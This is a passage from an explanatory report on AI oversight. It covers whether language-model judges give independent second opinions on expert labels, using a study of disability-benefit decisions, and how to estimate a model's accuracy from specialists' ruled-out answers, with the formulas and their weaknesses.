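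### Whether model judges are independent witnesses

Developers might also ask an AI model for a second opinion on the experts' labels. This helps little if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the experts. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a model agrees with the experts 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, which would raise odds of 9 to 1 in the experts' favour to only about 11 to 1. Agreement from an independent judge who is right 80% of the time would raise them to 36 to 1.

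*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with mental-health experts, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists, on a decision that Polish disability boards make. The experts and models read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. They judged how well each person functioned and whether the person needed constant or long-term help because of a limited ability to live independently. A "yes" on the need for help can entitle the person to benefits.

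Each expert judged ten cases. On average, psychologists answered "yes" 5.35 times, physicians 3.67 times and the models 3.57 times. Physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning similarly, so the gap seems to come from how they interpreted the question. Most physicians took the law's phrase "basic life needs" to mean things like eating, walking and getting dressed, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models defined the phrase much as the physicians did. One model mentioned communication, but this did not make it answer "yes" more often.

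The models therefore did not provide a neutral third view on the disagreement between the professions. A hospital that used a model to check its physicians might mistake a shared interpretation for independent support.

This is weaker evidence of a shared *error*. The researchers had no correct answers to compare against, and what the law should count as a basic need is partly a question of values. The models and the physicians had similar averages, but they may have said "yes" to different people. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

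The study also tested for two common reasoning errors. In some cases the researchers put all the bad news first, and in others they attached a photograph of the person looking unhappy. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models, though the changes may have been too subtle. A developer who tested only for such biases would have found no problem and missed the different readings of "basic life needs".

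The models averaged 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, compared with 29 for the experts. But higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group. A model that readily expresses doubt about its answers is not necessarily more likely to detect its errors.

Models are not independent of one another either, as the earlier tests of model panels showed. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong about a pair of sentences, about half of their mistakes were labelling the pair a contradiction when most human annotators did not. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the prompt style did not remove the errors that models share.

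### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert but not for a group of specialists. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from specialists' judgments about which answers are wrong.

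Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the correct one. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If not, the developer knows only that one answer is wrong. Let *q* be the share of these ruled-out answers that the AI system avoided. Its estimated accuracy is

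(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose each question has four possible answers and a model gets 70% of questions right. A third of its wrong answers, or 10% of all its answers, will happen to be the one the specialist ruled out. The model therefore avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

These labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the developer needs more of them. For equal precision, the number required is

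1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*

times as many, where *A* is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example. With 16 possible answers and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would be 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on several benchmarks. On medical exam questions, it gave an accuracy of 90.6% from ruled-out answers alone, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. But the researchers created the specialists' answers from the answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. The tests support the mathematics but don't show how well real cardiologists rule out heart disease.

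Real specialists' mistakes could make the accuracy estimate badly wrong, because the formula multiplies them by *K* − 1. Suppose there are four possible answers and 5% of the ruled-out answers are actually correct. A perfect model would give those correct answers, so it would avoid only 95% of the ruled-out answers, and its estimated accuracy would be 85%. A model that shared the specialists' misconceptions would avoid all of the ruled-out answers, so its estimated accuracy would be 100%, although it would be right only 95% of the time.

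Dividing the work keeps some errors from spreading. If cardiologists wrongly believe that a certain heart condition never affects young women, they will wrongly rule it out, but they won't influence what the cancer specialists say about cancer. However, each question goes to only one specialist, so nobody can contradict the cardiologist. If specialists in every field neglected base rates, dividing the questions among them would not help. It also doesn't help with the detectives' clips, because there are only two possible labels, and ruling out "truthful" is the same as choosing "lying".

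A developer could catch some of these mistakes by asking all the specialists a sample of the questions. Exactly one should say yes to each question. If they all say no, either one of them has ruled out the correct answer or the list of possible answers is incomplete. If two say yes, at least one is wrong. But if the cardiologist wrongly rules out a heart condition and the lung specialist wrongly says yes, there will still be exactly one yes, and the developer won't notice either mistake.
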